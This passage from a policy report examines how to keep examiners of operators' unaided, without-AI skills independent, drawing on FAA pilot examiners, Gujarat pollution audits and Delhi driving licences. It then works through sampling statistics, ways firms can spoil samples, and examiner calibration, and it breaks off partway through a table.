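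Rival firms have a motive to be strict examiners, since a competitor that fails a test could lose business. But they know that the competitor may examine them next year, so two firms can start passing each other's people without discussing it. America's big accounting firms used to review one another's work. Around the start of 2002, Deloitte & Touche gave Arthur Andersen a clean review while the scandal over Andersen's audits of Enron was breaking. Congress then created the PCAOB to inspect the auditors of listed companies from outside.

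An international body has no stake in any company's profits. Its inspectors could still feel pressure if a state can refuse to admit them or threaten the body's budget.

### Pilots who pay their own examiner

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has inspectors who can test pilots, but most American candidates take their checkride with a private examiner authorised by the FAA. An FAA inspector may check the examiner's flying before they start testing candidates. The candidate pays the examiner's fee, which has reached $1,600 in some cases, according to *FAA Clears Flight School to Conduct Check Rides for Outside Students* (Walsh, 2026).

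Private examiners gave 153,967 practical tests in the year to September 2025, according to figures from a flight schools' association in afm.aero's *FSANA Data Shows Majority of FAA Practical Tests Completed by Small Group* (2025). Of the 1,122 examiners, 264 gave 52.9% of the tests, an average of just over 300 each. The busiest 22 gave more than 500 each, while 319 gave fewer than 50.

Suppose an examiner charges $1,000 per test and gives 300 tests a year. A flight school that sends 60 candidates a year brings the examiner $60,000, and it can send next year's candidates elsewhere if too many fail. Busy examiners aren't necessarily lenient, since they may just work full-time near large schools. To find out whether they are lenient, the FAA would need to compare each examiner's pass rate with the results of independent retests.

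The shortage of examiners may protect their independence. Walsh reports that students sometimes wait two to three months for a test. An examiner with a queue that long can fail people without running out of work. If examiners became plentiful, they would have to compete for candidates, and being lenient is one way to compete. Adding examiners could therefore weaken the system unless someone other than the candidate chooses the examiner.

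Examiners can also have a financial reason to fail people. A candidate who fails has to take the test again, and if the same examiner charges for the second attempt, every fail brings in more income. An independent examiner must therefore have nothing to gain from a fail.

#### Schools that test their own students

Some flight schools can examine their own students. Federal rules allow this only if at least 90% of a school's recent students passed on their first attempt with an FAA inspector or an examiner the school doesn't employ. That is a sensible precaution, but the pass rate comes from before the school could pass its own students.

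Epic Flight Academy (2025), a large school in Florida, announced that it had received this authority for private licences and instrument ratings. Several of its senior instructors conduct the tests. The school expects shorter waits and lower costs, and its director of flight operations said that instructors and examiners could "align training and testing closely".

That closeness can help, because examiners see which skills the instructors are neglecting. But if a school's instructors misunderstand a procedure, they will teach the mistake, and its examiners may pass students who make it. Similarly, if a power company's training department ran its unaided tests, the examiners would know the control room better than outsiders but would probably share the company's misunderstandings.

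On 11 November 2026, Paragon Flight Training, also in Florida, became the first school with authority to test students from other schools. Paragon selects and qualifies the examiners itself, under FAA oversight. It will start with its own students, according to Godlewski (2026) in *Paragon Flight Training Earns FAA’s First AC ODA Approval*. Walsh adds that Paragon planned its first test for the week of 7 December and hoped to have six to eight examiners by mid-2027.

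Once outsiders arrive, Paragon will be examining its competitors' customers. It could gain by being strict, because a run of fails would make another school look bad, or by being lenient, because easy tests attract fee-paying candidates. The FAA's test standards stay the same, but Paragon's examiners will decide whether each candidate has met them.

#### Asking candidates about their examiner

In 2024 Congress ordered the FAA to set up a survey to track examiners' performance. The FAA (2022) had already agreed, in its reply to a working group on examiner reform, that a survey would usefully supplement interviews with people who had recently taken a test. It rejected the group's proposed limit of six tests a day per examiner and postponed considering a national structure for selecting and overseeing examiners.

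The FAA's notice *Designated Pilot Examiners: Post-Activity Survey* (2025) describes the planned survey. It would be voluntary, with about twelve yes-or-no questions on the examiner's professionalism, the setting, the content of the test, and the length of its ground and flight portions. The FAA took public comments until 27 February 2026 and still had to request approval from the White House budget office. That notice appears to be the latest official information on the survey's status.

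The FAA expects about 49,000 pilots a year to respond to its proposed survey about their examiners, according to General Aviation News' *FAA Proposes Pilots Complete DPE Survey After Check Rides* (2026). That is less than a third of the number of tests given in fiscal 2025. Readers who commented on the article, including an examiner, predicted that candidates who passed would praise their examiners and those who failed would complain.

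The candidates who know most about a lenient examiner have the least reason to report one. Asking candidates factual questions avoids some of this problem. A pilot who enjoyed an easy test might still answer truthfully that the flight lasted 20 minutes or that the examiner skipped the landing with a simulated engine failure. Several such answers about one examiner would justify a closer look.

### Retesting people after doubts about their examiner

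The FAA has a stronger remedy when it stops trusting an examiner, because federal law lets it re-examine anyone who holds a pilot's licence. In July 2020 it used this power on people whom Michael Puehler of Cincinnati had tested between October 2008 and December 2019. It had investigated and concluded that it had reason to doubt their competence.

AOPA's *Pilots who flew with discredited examiner face reexamination* reports that the order could affect several hundred pilots. According to an online profile that AOPA found, Puehler had spent 11 years as an FAA inspector whose duties included overseeing private examiners. If that is right, experience as an inspector did not guarantee sound testing. Puehler did not reply to AOPA's request for comment.

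The FAA's *Reexamination of Airmen Tested by Michael A. Puehler* (2020) contains the instructions to inspectors. Each pilot had to take the complete current test with an FAA inspector, normally within 15 days of receiving a letter. A pilot who needed time to practise could hand in the licence for up to 30 days. Anyone who failed could try again or give up the licence or rating. A second fail would lead to revocation unless the pilot surrendered the licence or rating. The FAA would move to suspend pilots who ignored the letter.

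Some pilots were exempt because they had since passed a more advanced test with someone else. For example, a private pilot who had since earned a commercial licence for the same kind of aircraft didn't need a retest. An airline transport licence exempted a pilot from repeating the instrument test but not the private one. No later test exempted anyone from repeating a commercial test or an instructor's first test. Military and civilian staff supporting American forces abroad could delay the retest until six months after their return.

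AOPA objected to mass retests except in the most egregious cases. The FAA charged no fee, but pilots had to provide an aircraft and pay for any refresher lessons. The FAA had taken similar action over an examiner in the Las Vegas area in 2012 and, after a complaint, over one in the Northeast in 2013. In its notice on the Puehler case, the FAA refers to its investigation but doesn't explain how it began. The tests in doubt went back 11 years.

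In a more recent case, the FAA in December 2022 ordered retests for people whom Donald Lee of Anchorage, Alaska, had tested between July 2018 and May 2022. FAA's *Reexamination of Airmen Tested by Donald R. Lee* (2022) limits the retests to instrument ratings and tests for instrument instructors. The tests in question numbered 140, according to AVweb's *FAA Invalidates 140 Checkrides In Alaska*.

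In the discussion under that headline, a pilot with 2,100 hours of flying wrote that Lee's tests had been thorough and complained that the FAA had named no specific deficiency and no accident. The lack of accidents is weak evidence either way, because even poorly qualified pilots seldom crash. But the complaint about the unnamed deficiency is fair, because people who lose time and money to a retest should know what was wrong with the first test. An examiner should also be able to appeal the finding to someone who doesn't work for the regulator.

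#### What a retest can't show

If an examiner is found to be corrupt, inspectors can test the same people again with a different examiner, whereas they can't rerun a past decision. But a retest measures only current skill. A pilot who should have failed in 2009 could have become excellent by 2020, and another who passed properly in 2009 might fail because they had hardly flown since. The FAA also used its current standards, and pilots could practise first. The FAA could therefore learn from the retests whether those people were fit to fly in 2020, but much less about whether Puehler had tested them properly. Retesting also couldn't undo any flights that unqualified pilots had made in the meantime.

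A competence clause usually concerns present skill, so this is a small loss. It is a bigger problem when trying to catch a bad examiner, so retests for that purpose have to happen within days or weeks, before people learn or forget much. Two field experiments in India show what quick, independent rechecks can reveal.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution had to send the regulator a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, much as an American pilot chooses and pays an examiner.

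The rules already included safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could lose it for false reports, and could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. Yet factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, and at most factories the required measurements would have cost more than that, so some auditors were evidently not taking them all.

#### Changing who chose and who paid

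The researchers took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years. The other half kept the old system. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
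- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. These colleges never competed for the same audits.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings.

Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also sent the engineering colleges to repeat the readings at factories under the old system. Auditors had reported only 7% of these factories above the legal limit for fine particles from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors had reported most factories as just inside the limit, where a reading would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed compliance.

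Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a false pass. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the factories with the new rules, which largely rules out the explanation that the reform just attracted more honest firms. The factories under the new rules also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest sites.

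The reform didn't stop all false reporting. Under the new rules, 39% of the particle readings auditors reported were just inside the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

#### Why the parts belong together

The experiment can't show how much each part contributed, because every factory in the reformed group got the whole package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments had an effect of their own. But this evidence is weaker because it comes from a comparison over time rather than between randomly assigned groups.

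Duflo and colleagues argue that each part would do little alone. Random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work. Without rechecks, a better-paid auditor can keep the extra money and still take a side payment. Rechecks are a weak threat if factories still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency brings in customers.

The existing rotation rule achieved so little for the same reason. Auditors had to leave a factory after three years, but the next factory also wanted someone lenient. Rotation breaks up an auditor's friendship with one client, but the auditor still needs to please other clients.

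Gujarat later adopted much of this design. According to 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds evaluations of development policy, the regulator's leadership approved fixed fees, random assignment and rechecks in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also reports that the 2015 guidelines require random assignment.

An examiner's work is harder to recheck than an auditor's. An operator may well do better on a second test after two hours in a simulator, whereas measuring a chimney doesn't improve it. An instrument reading is also more definite than a judgement about whether a crew communicated clearly. The experiment is good evidence about how payment and choice affect people who report on their clients, but the 80% figure shouldn't be applied to skill tests.

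### Driving licences in Delhi

Salaried officials aren't automatically independent either. *Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?* (Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues, 2006) followed 822 men as they applied for driving licences in New Delhi in 2004 and 2005. Government officials ran the road test, and applicants had to use their own district's office.

The researchers randomly assigned applicants to three groups. The first could earn a large bonus by getting a licence within 31 days of starting, one day more than the legal minimum. The second got free driving lessons straight away, and the third was a comparison group. After people had obtained their licences, the researchers gave them a surprise independent driving test.

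In the bonus group, 69% failed the surprise test. People failed only if they knew so little about operating a car that the tester refused to take them on the road. Yet people in this group were about 20 percentage points more likely to get a licence than the comparison group, and got it about 40% faster.

Being able to drive helped much less, as people with free lessons were 29 percentage points less likely to get a licence than those with the bonus. The 2006 paper found no statistically significant advantage for the lesson group over the comparison group, but the published version, *Obtaining a Driver's License in India* (2007), reports that both the lesson group and the bonus group were more likely than the comparison group to get a licence.

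#### How people avoided the test

The researchers found no direct bribes. Applicants instead hired agents who had arrangements with the officials. Only 12% of applicants who used an agent took the official road test, compared with nearly everyone who never used one. On average, applicants paid more than twice the official fees.

Officials also created the demand for agents by failing people arbitrarily. About 35% of the people who took the official test without an agent failed their first attempt, and the rate was the same for good and bad drivers. A competent driver who failed could either try again or pay an agent. Although their salaries didn't depend on the result, officials could still make money by failing competent drivers.

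The researchers then sent actors with different problems to the agents. All the actors who said they had no time to learn to drive could get a licence at the usual price. Agents were much more likely to turn away actors without proof of age or address, and almost no agents could get round the 30-day minimum. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that superiors could check documents and dates later, but couldn't check whether someone had known how to drive.

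This is an exception to the idea that demonstrations are harder to fake than records. An official could skip the demonstration because it left nothing for a supervisor to examine, while the paperwork was harder to avoid because it left a record. An unaided test also needs a record, such as a video of the control room, the simulator's data and the examiner's marks for each step. Without these, an inspector who receives a list of passes knows little more about whether and how people were tested than the Delhi officials' superiors did.

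The study covered only men approached outside four licensing offices, so its percentages may not hold for all applicants in Delhi, let alone for other countries. The bonus also gave people an unusual reason to hurry, though a company that needs a pass to keep using its AI would be in a hurry too.

### A procedure for assigning and checking examiners

The two experiments and the American cases suggest a procedure that an agreement could use, starting with a pool of examiners whom both sides accept. Examiners should pass the unaided test themselves before joining the pool, just as a new private examiner in the United States may have to demonstrate flying skill to the FAA.

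The body that runs the tests selects the crew, then draws an examiner at random. Neither the company nor the crew can choose the examiner. They can reject one only for a listed conflict, such as recent employment at the company, though each side might also get one unexplained refusal a year. If refusals were unlimited, a company could keep refusing until it got a lenient examiner.

Companies pay into a central fund according to how many people are on their post-holder registers. The fund pays examiners the same fee for a pass and a fail, and the fee has to cover a thorough test. A different examiner conducts any second attempt, so nobody earns more by failing people. If states pay instead, they should commit the money for several years so that one state can't cut the funding after a bad result.

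An examiner can't test at the same site twice in a row, and can't take a job with a company for perhaps two years after testing its staff. A yearly limit on tests would also reduce the number of results put in doubt by a bad examiner. A bad examiner who gives 500 tests a year for 11 years leaves 5,500 results in doubt, compared with 1,100 under a limit of 100 a year.

A second examiner marks the recordings of a random 20% of tests, drawn from both passes and fails, without knowing the first examiner's decision. Fails are included because examiners can use false fails to extract money. A smaller random group takes a new test on a different fault within two weeks, because a recording can look convincing even if the crew knew the scenario beforehand.

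If each test has a 20% chance of being rechecked, an examiner who wrongly passes ten people has an 89% chance of having at least one of those tests rechecked. The chance of getting caught is lower, because the second examiner might miss the error. An examiner who wrongly passes only one person has an 80% chance of avoiding a recheck, so rechecks work better against habitual leniency than against one large bribe. For jobs where one false pass could cause a disaster, two examiners could mark every test.

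Duflo and colleagues' accuracy payments don't transfer easily to skill tests. In Gujarat, the repeat reading was close to the truth, but the second mark in a skill test is another person's opinion. Examiners who earn more for matching it may start giving whatever mark they expect a colleague to give. It would be safer to keep pay flat and remove examiners for clear errors, such as passing a crew that missed a compulsory step. Honest examiners can disagree about borderline performances, so an agreement needs a separate way to keep their standards consistent.

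The testing body keeps a list of who examined whom. If it removes an examiner for misconduct, it retests everyone that person passed since the last trustworthy check, starting with those in the most dangerous jobs. The FAA's exemption is worth copying, since it spares anyone who has since passed an equally demanding test with another examiner from repeating the old one. With yearly tests, that would mostly limit retests to one year's passes.

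#### Adapting it for rival states

Two rival states might agree on only a very small pool of examiners. Each test could instead have one examiner from each side, drawn at random from separate lists. They would mark independently before discussing the result. The inspected state's examiner would have a motive to pass the crew and the rival's examiner a motive to fail it, so agreement between them would be fairly convincing.

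When the examiners disagree, a third examiner from a neutral country could mark the recording. Sending every disagreement to politicians would turn a technical question about a pump into a diplomatic dispute. If more than a few states join, they can also arrange the draws so that no two states regularly examine each other, which makes it harder for them to tacitly agree to pass each other's people.

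### Costs of the procedure

The rechecks add fairly little work. Suppose an agreement requires 1,000 crew tests a year, and each takes one examiner one day. Marking 200 recordings at half a day each would add 100 days, and retesting 50 crews would add another 50, for a total of 15% more examiner time. The retests would also need simulator time and relief staff. Using two examiners for every first test would add 1,000 days, so it makes sense to reserve the second examiner for the most dangerous jobs or the most distrustful parties.

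The fee may rise more. In Gujarat, the central fund paid auditors nearly twice what factories had been paying. But the old price was low partly because auditors weren't doing all the work, so this doesn't mean independence doubles the cost of an honest audit.

#### Shortages and delay

Finding enough examiners could be harder than paying them. American student pilots who wait months for a test often buy extra flying time to stay in practice. At a power company, a long wait could leave an operator working after their last pass has expired, or take a competent operator off a shift already short of staff. A company could also use the queue as an excuse for never testing its weakest people.

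Central assignment might shorten some queues, because it can send work to examiners who have time. If each of the 319 American examiners who gave fewer than 50 tests had given 50 more, they would have added almost 16,000 tests, about 10% of the total. Some of them probably live far from the busy schools or prefer to work part-time, so the real gain would be smaller.

Better scheduling can also shorten the wait for a test. Godlewski (2026), in *ATP Flight School Slashes Check Ride Wait Times*, reports that one large school used its own booking software and a larger fleet to get students tested almost immediately. Small firms may not be able to do the same, so a testing body would need to reserve places for them.

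If delays persist, it would be better to let the company's own staff examine the less dangerous tasks, with outside rechecks, than to drop the outside examiner from the important ones. The testing body could also extend an expired pass for a short, fixed period when it has no examiner available, but it should not do so when the company caused the delay.

#### Losing people who know the job

An examiner chosen at random may never have seen the control room. Grid operators use different software and their grids have different weak points, so an outsider could mistake an unusual but sound decision for an error. The people who know a site best usually work there, used to work there or sell it equipment, so a strict conflict-of-interest rule could exclude nearly all of them.

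A local specialist could sit beside the examiner, explain the equipment and check that the scenario is realistic, but have no vote on the result. The examiner should record any explanation of a disputed step so that the second examiner can hear it. This makes it harder for the specialist to talk the examiner into a pass unnoticed.

The shortage of expertise could get worse. If AI runs most grids for ten years, the people who remember running them by hand will retire, and younger examiners will come from the workforce whose skill is in doubt. The testing body would have to give its examiners regular practice without AI and retest them, starting while experienced people are still there to teach.

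## How many people to test and what the results show

Having outside examiners test every operator in a large company would be too expensive under most agreements, so inspectors would usually test a sample and draw conclusions about the rest. Countries already accept this kind of evidence about their own people. In the 2025 round of the OECD's PISA school tests, more than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies represented about 33 million 15-year-olds (Cormann, 2026, *International launch of PISA 2025*). PISA estimates how well students do on average, while an inspector needs to know only whether too many of the staff have lost the skill.

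### How many tests it takes to find a problem

Suppose at first that the test is never wrong and that inspectors draw names at random from a large workforce. If a share p of the staff is incompetent, each draw has a probability of 1 − p of picking someone competent. The chance that n draws include at least one incompetent person is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 10% of the staff are incompetent, 29 tests give a 95% chance of catching at least one of them. It takes 59 tests if the share is 5%, and 299 if it is 1%. The size of the workforce hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. Vets use similar arithmetic to show that animals are free of a disease. *Use of Field Based Loop Mediated Isothermal Amplification (LAMP) Technology* describes a plan to test for African swine fever on an island in Timor-Leste by taking 29 random samples from a population of 5,000. If all were negative,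 the planners could be 95% confident that the disease had infected less than 10% of the population.

Twenty-nine passes don't prove that everyone is competent. If 3% of the staff were incompetent, 29 tests would miss all of them 41% of the time. Similarly, *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* (Michael, Smith and colleagues, 2018) explains that a survey can never prove that nobody is infected with a parasite, but it can show that infection above a stated level is unlikely.

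So an agreement has to say what share of incompetent staff would be a breach. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a similar threshold when it checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material. Its inspectors plan their samples around the chance of detecting the loss of one "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a bomb, as Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021) explain in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*.

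In a small workforce, inspectors need fewer tests because they don't draw the same person twice. Suppose 10 of 100 operators are incompetent and inspectors test 25. They miss the problem only if all ten are among the 75 people left out. The chance of that is 75/100 × 74/99 × … × 66/91, which is just under 5%, so 25 tests are enough, compared with 29 in a large workforce. The reduction doesn't help much in a single control room. If two of 20 operators are incompetent, inspectors need 16 tests to have at least a 95% chance of including one of them, so they might as well test everyone.

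A company that wants to cheat will put its weak operators where inspectors are least likely to find them. Bevill and colleagues make the same assumption about people who divert nuclear material, and calculate the chance of catching the diversion that is hardest to detect. If inspectors always test 25 of the 100 operators in one control room and five of the 100 in another, a company that moves its ten incompetent operators from the first room to the second cuts the chance of catching at least one of them from 95% to 42%. Inspectors should either sample both rooms equally or keep the split secret until they arrive.

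### When competent people sometimes fail

Tests sometimes fail competent people and pass incompetent ones, so an agreement can't treat a single failure as a breach. If a competent person has a 5% chance of failing and inspectors test 30 people from a fully competent workforce, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%.

Factories solved this problem long ago for deliveries of parts. A buyer and a supplier agree on how many parts to inspect and how many defects to allow. *Attribute Sampling Plans* explains that choosing these two numbers well protects the buyer from bad deliveries and the supplier from having good ones rejected.

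But a rule designed for parts may be far too strict for people. Under one standard from ISO (2017), the international standards body, the buyer accepts a delivery if the first sample has no defects and rejects it if there are two or more. If there is exactly one, the buyer takes a second sample, which must have none. If each sample has 30 people and the test wrongly fails 5% of competent people, a fully competent workforce would pass only 29% of the time.

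### A plan for 60 people

A better plan is for inspectors to test 60 people drawn at random from a large workforce and pass the company if no more than six fail. We assume that 5% of competent people fail the test and 30% of incompetent people pass it.

The first step is to find the chance that a randomly chosen person fails. In a fully competent workforce it is 5%, so inspectors should expect three failures. If 20% of the staff are incompetent, it is:

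0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.18

That makes 10.8 failures on average, but luck could push the number up or down. If f is the chance that one person fails, the probability of exactly x failures is:

C(60, x) × f^x × (1 − f)^(60 − x)

C(60, x) is the number of ways to choose x people out of 60. For the competent workforce, the probabilities of zero to six failures are 4.6%, 14.5%, 22.6%, 23.0%, 17.2%, 10.2% and 4.9%. They add up to 97%, the chance that the company passes. The same sum with f = 0.18 comes to about 7%.

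Those results depend heavily on the assumptions:

| Plan | Fully competent workforce passes | Workforce with 20% incompetent passes |
|---|---|---|
| Test 60, allow 6 failures | 97% | 7% |
| Allow 4 failures instead | 82% | 1% |
| Allow 8 failures instead | 99.7% | 22% |
| Competent people fail 10% of the time, not 5% | 61% | 1% |
| Incompetent people pass 50% of the time, not 30% | 97% | 25% |
| Test 30, allow 3 failures | 94% | 19% |
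| Test 120, allow 12 failures | 99% | 1% |

Testing more people helps both sides, while changing the number of allowed failures helps one and hurts the other. The plan distinguishes a good workforce from a bad one much more reliably than it judges one in between. For example, a company where 10% of the staff are incompetent passes 46% of the time.

#### Finding the error rates

The number of failures to allow depends on how often competent people fail, so testers need to measure that rate. Disease surveys need a similar measurement, the false-positive rate. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, a paper on tapeworm infections, warns that a wrong estimate of this rate can lead officials to declare an infected region free of disease, or the reverse.

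Inspectors could try the competence test on people who did the job by hand last month and on trainees who haven't learned it yet. They would need many people, because even if they tested 100 competent people and five failed, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. At 11%, a fully competent workforce would pass the 60-person plan only about half the time.

Inspectors can deal with false fails using fewer resources by retesting the people who fail. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes how vets trying to show that a disease is absent investigate each positive result until they confirm it or rule it out. Inspectors could similarly give a new fault to everyone who fails, within a day or two and before any training, and count as failures only those who fail twice. If the two results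 are independent, a competent person has a 0.25% chance of failing both tests and an incompetent person has a 49% chance.

The company could then pass if at most one of the 60 failed twice. A fully competent workforce would pass 99% of the time, and one with 20% incompetent staff would pass about 1% of the time. With 10% incompetent staff, the chance of passing would drop from 46% to 18%. Retesting would add about three tests for the competent workforce and 11 for the one with 20% incompetent staff. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because a competent person who panics in front of examiners may well panic both times.

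#### The American rule for reactor operators

American reactor operators take a practical test every year and a written exam every two years, and their employer usually runs both. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024), inspectors record a deficiency if more than 20% of individuals or of crews fail. Under the NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Significance Determination Process* (2019), a failure rate above 40% becomes a "white" finding, which leads to extra inspection. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Licensed Operator Requalification Significance Determination Process* (2025) says that both thresholds rest on "expert judgement" and that experience has shown they work.

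The 20% threshold would be too lenient for a sample. In the 60-person plan, it would allow 12 failures, and a workforce with 20% incompetent staff would pass 72% of the time. This matters less at a reactor because every operator takes the test, and inspectors check that those who fail get more training and then pass. An inspector who tests 60 people out of 2,000 leaves most of the incompetent staff untested and still working, so the result has to provide evidence about the people who weren't tested.

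### What can spoil the sample

All these calculations assume that inspectors draw at random from everyone who does the job, and that everyone they draw takes the test.

#### A false register

If a company has 2,000 operators, 400 of them incompetent, and leaves 300 of the incompetent ones off the post-holder register, the share of incompetent people on the register falls from 20% to about 6%. The company's chance of passing the 60-person plan then rises from 7% to 72%, even if the examiners do everything right.

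The register should therefore list people by the work they do, since a company can easily change a job title. American rules on drug testing in transport take this approach. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *What Employers Need to Know About DOT Drug and Alcohol Testing* (2025) lists the duties that make someone subject to testing, and in aviation it includes people who perform them under contract. The NRC also covers licence holders who don't currently work shifts, because they could soon return to the control room. Its inspectors compare the agency's list of licensed operators with the people who took the exam, and ask about anyone missing.

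A rival's inspectors wouldn't have a list of their own, but they could pick past shifts at random, find out from rosters and system logins who was at the desk, and look for those names on the register. The formula for a perfect test applies here too. If unregistered people worked 5% of shifts, checking 59 shifts would give a 95% chance of finding at least one, provided the rosters hadn't been falsified. Payroll records are a useful second check because banks and tax offices hold copies. They are less useful when the government under inspection controls the tax office, which is a reason to visit some shifts in person as well.

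#### Staff swapped in before the draw

A company could also hire skilled operators shortly before an inspection, add them to the register and let them go afterwards. The register would be accurate on the day but misleading about the rest of the year. Inspectors could sample only people who had worked a minimum number of shifts in the previous three months, and check a few weeks later whether those tested were still on the payroll and roster. New staff would need a separate test before their first shift, so that a company couldn't use the shift minimum to avoid having them tested.

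Staff who have been tested should stay in the pool for later random tests. The trade magazine Work Truck explains that American trucking companies must keep drivers in the pool for random drug tests even if they have already been selected that year. Otherwise, a driver tested in January would know they wouldn't be tested again that year. The companies must also provide an up-to-date list of drivers before each draw.

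#### Sick leave on test day

People who miss a test are often not a random group. In the 2025 PISA round, schools in Catalonia excluded 591 of the 2,545 students selected, or 23.2%, although the recommended maximum was 5%. Catalan News' *Incident in PISA tests mean Catalan results not comparable with other territories* (2026) reports that nobody had checked the exemptions beforehand. The region scored 502 points in science, up from 477 in 2022 and above the Spanish average of 477, according to Catalan News' *PISA tests* (2026). The OECD left the result out of its international reports. Catalan students may have improved, but schools excluded 493 of the 591 because of cognitive, behavioural or emotional disabilities, so the sample probably lost many of its lowest scorers.

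In the 2023 round of TIMSS, another international school test, half of the countries exceeded the 5% limit on exclusions for fourth-grade pupils, according to IEA (2025), which runs the test. Those countries had less reason to cheat than a company that could lose the right to use its AI.

If 12 of the 60 people in a sample are incompetent and half of those 12 call in sick, inspectors should expect 6.6 failures instead of 10.8, which leaves the company with a good chance of passing. Inspectors shouldn't let the company choose replacements, or even draw new names themselves, because both would remove weak operators from the sample. They should test absentees when they return, and count anyone who hasn't taken the test by a deadline as a failure. If four people have failed and three are missing, the company would have to wait for its result, because those three could decide it.

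#### People who learned the same mistakes

Operators at one site share trainers, procedures and a simulator, so if one of them can't restart a power station, the others may not be able to either. The 60 results are then less informative than 60 independent ones. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives a correction for animals from the same herd, called the design effect:

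D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

Here b is the number of people tested at each site, and ρ measures how alike people at the same site are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than people at different sites and 1 if they are identical. If inspectors test 12 people at each of five sites and ρ is 0.2, D is 3.2, and the 60 tests give about as much information as 19 independent ones. With the same ρ, testing three people at each of 20 sites would give about as much as 43. Stevenson reports that ρ is typically below 0.05 for non-communicable diseases. It could be higher for skills that people learned from the same instructor, so inspectors would have to estimate it from their first results.

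#### Crews

Individual results may be weak evidence of whether a crew can do the job. Suppose 20% of operators are incompetent and the company puts them into crews of five at random. If one incompetent member is enough to ruin the response, 67% of crews will be inadequate. If any three competent members can manage, only 6% will be inadequate, even though the individual results are the same.

If the agreement promises that crews can cope, inspectors should draw whole crews from the shift roster and test them as they normally work. The NRC calculates separate failure rates for individuals and crews. Testing 60 people in crews of five gives only 12 crew results, so it takes many more people to learn as much about crews as about individuals. If a site has only five or six crews, inspectors should test all of them.

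### How often to test

Skill fades between tests. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combines 457 reports on skills that have a physical component, such as operating equipment. People who stopped using a skill lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. These are averages over very different tasks, and losing half of the gain doesn't necessarily put someone below the pass mark. But they suggest that a year is a long time to leave a skill untested when AI has completely taken it over.

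Inspectors could work out how often people need to practise and be tested by recording how long before the test each person last practised. Suppose 6% of people fail three months after their last practice, 8% after six months and 20% after nine. In that case, everyone should practise and take a test at least every six months.

Outside inspectors can't do all of that testing. If they tested 60 of a company's 1,000 operators each year, the average operator would wait almost 17 years to be tested. The company would have to run the regular tests for everyone, and the inspectors' random sample would show whether those tests were keeping people competent.

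If inspectors come on the same date every year, a company can let its training lapse after they leave and restore it before they return. Random dates prevent this. Inspecting every three months instead of once a year would reveal problems sooner, but it would cost four times as much. Spreading the 60 tests over the year costs little more, but five tests a month reveal problems slowly. If 20% of staff are incompetent, there is a 37% chance that all five people tested in a month pass.

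#### Why a pass has a date

Passing an inspection in March is evidence about the people on a company's register in March. By September, some will have left and others may have forgotten how to work without the AI. If 20% have become incompetent by then, the company would have only a 7% chance of passing the same inspection.

Old results still have some value. Meletis and colleagues describe methods that combine past surveys with the chance that a disease has arrived since. To apply this to a company, suppose an inspector considers only two equally likely possibilities, that the whole workforce is competent or that 20% of it is incompetent. After the company passes the 60-person plan, the inspector can be about 94% confident that the workforce is competent. If one competent workforce in ten lapses each year, that confidence falls to 84% by the next annual inspection, and a second pass raises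 it to almost 99%.

The chance of a lapse is the hardest number to estimate, and it can change suddenly, for example if a company lays off its most experienced operators or lets the AI take over a task that people used to do by hand. An agreement could require a new inspection after any such change, even if the company passed the last one a month earlier.

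## Holding firms and states to the same standard

Suppose inspectors test 60 operators in each of two countries, and six fail in each. These results suggest that the two workforces are equally good only if failing means the same thing in both places. One country's examiners may start the clock at the first alarm, while the other's start it when the crew reports the fault. One country's simulator may also display a failed line more clearly. These differences can arise even if every examiner is honest and works from the same written standard.

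Such differences would matter a lot in an agreement between rivals. The side with stricter examiners would have to give up some use of AI because of a weakness that the other side's tests don't detect, so it would soon have a reason to mark less strictly.

### Calibrating examiners

Examiners can bring their standards together by marking the same performances. Organisers film a set of tests, including plenty of borderline ones, and every examiner marks them independently. The examiners then compare marks, argue about the differences, and record an agreed mark for each test, with reasons. Before new examiners test anyone, they have to come close to the agreed marks on recordings they haven't seen. Everyone repeats the exercise from time to time because standards drift. US airlines that collect first-look data under the Advanced Qualification Program also train their evaluators to mark consistently.

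The obvious measure of agreement is the share of recordings on which two examiners reach the same decision, but this flatters them when most candidates pass. Two examiners who each passed 80% of candidates by drawing lots would still agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, which the American psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

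It is 1 if the examiners always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would produce. Here are three invented pairs of examiners who each mark 100 recordings:

| | Both pass | Only A passes | Only B passes | Both fail | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
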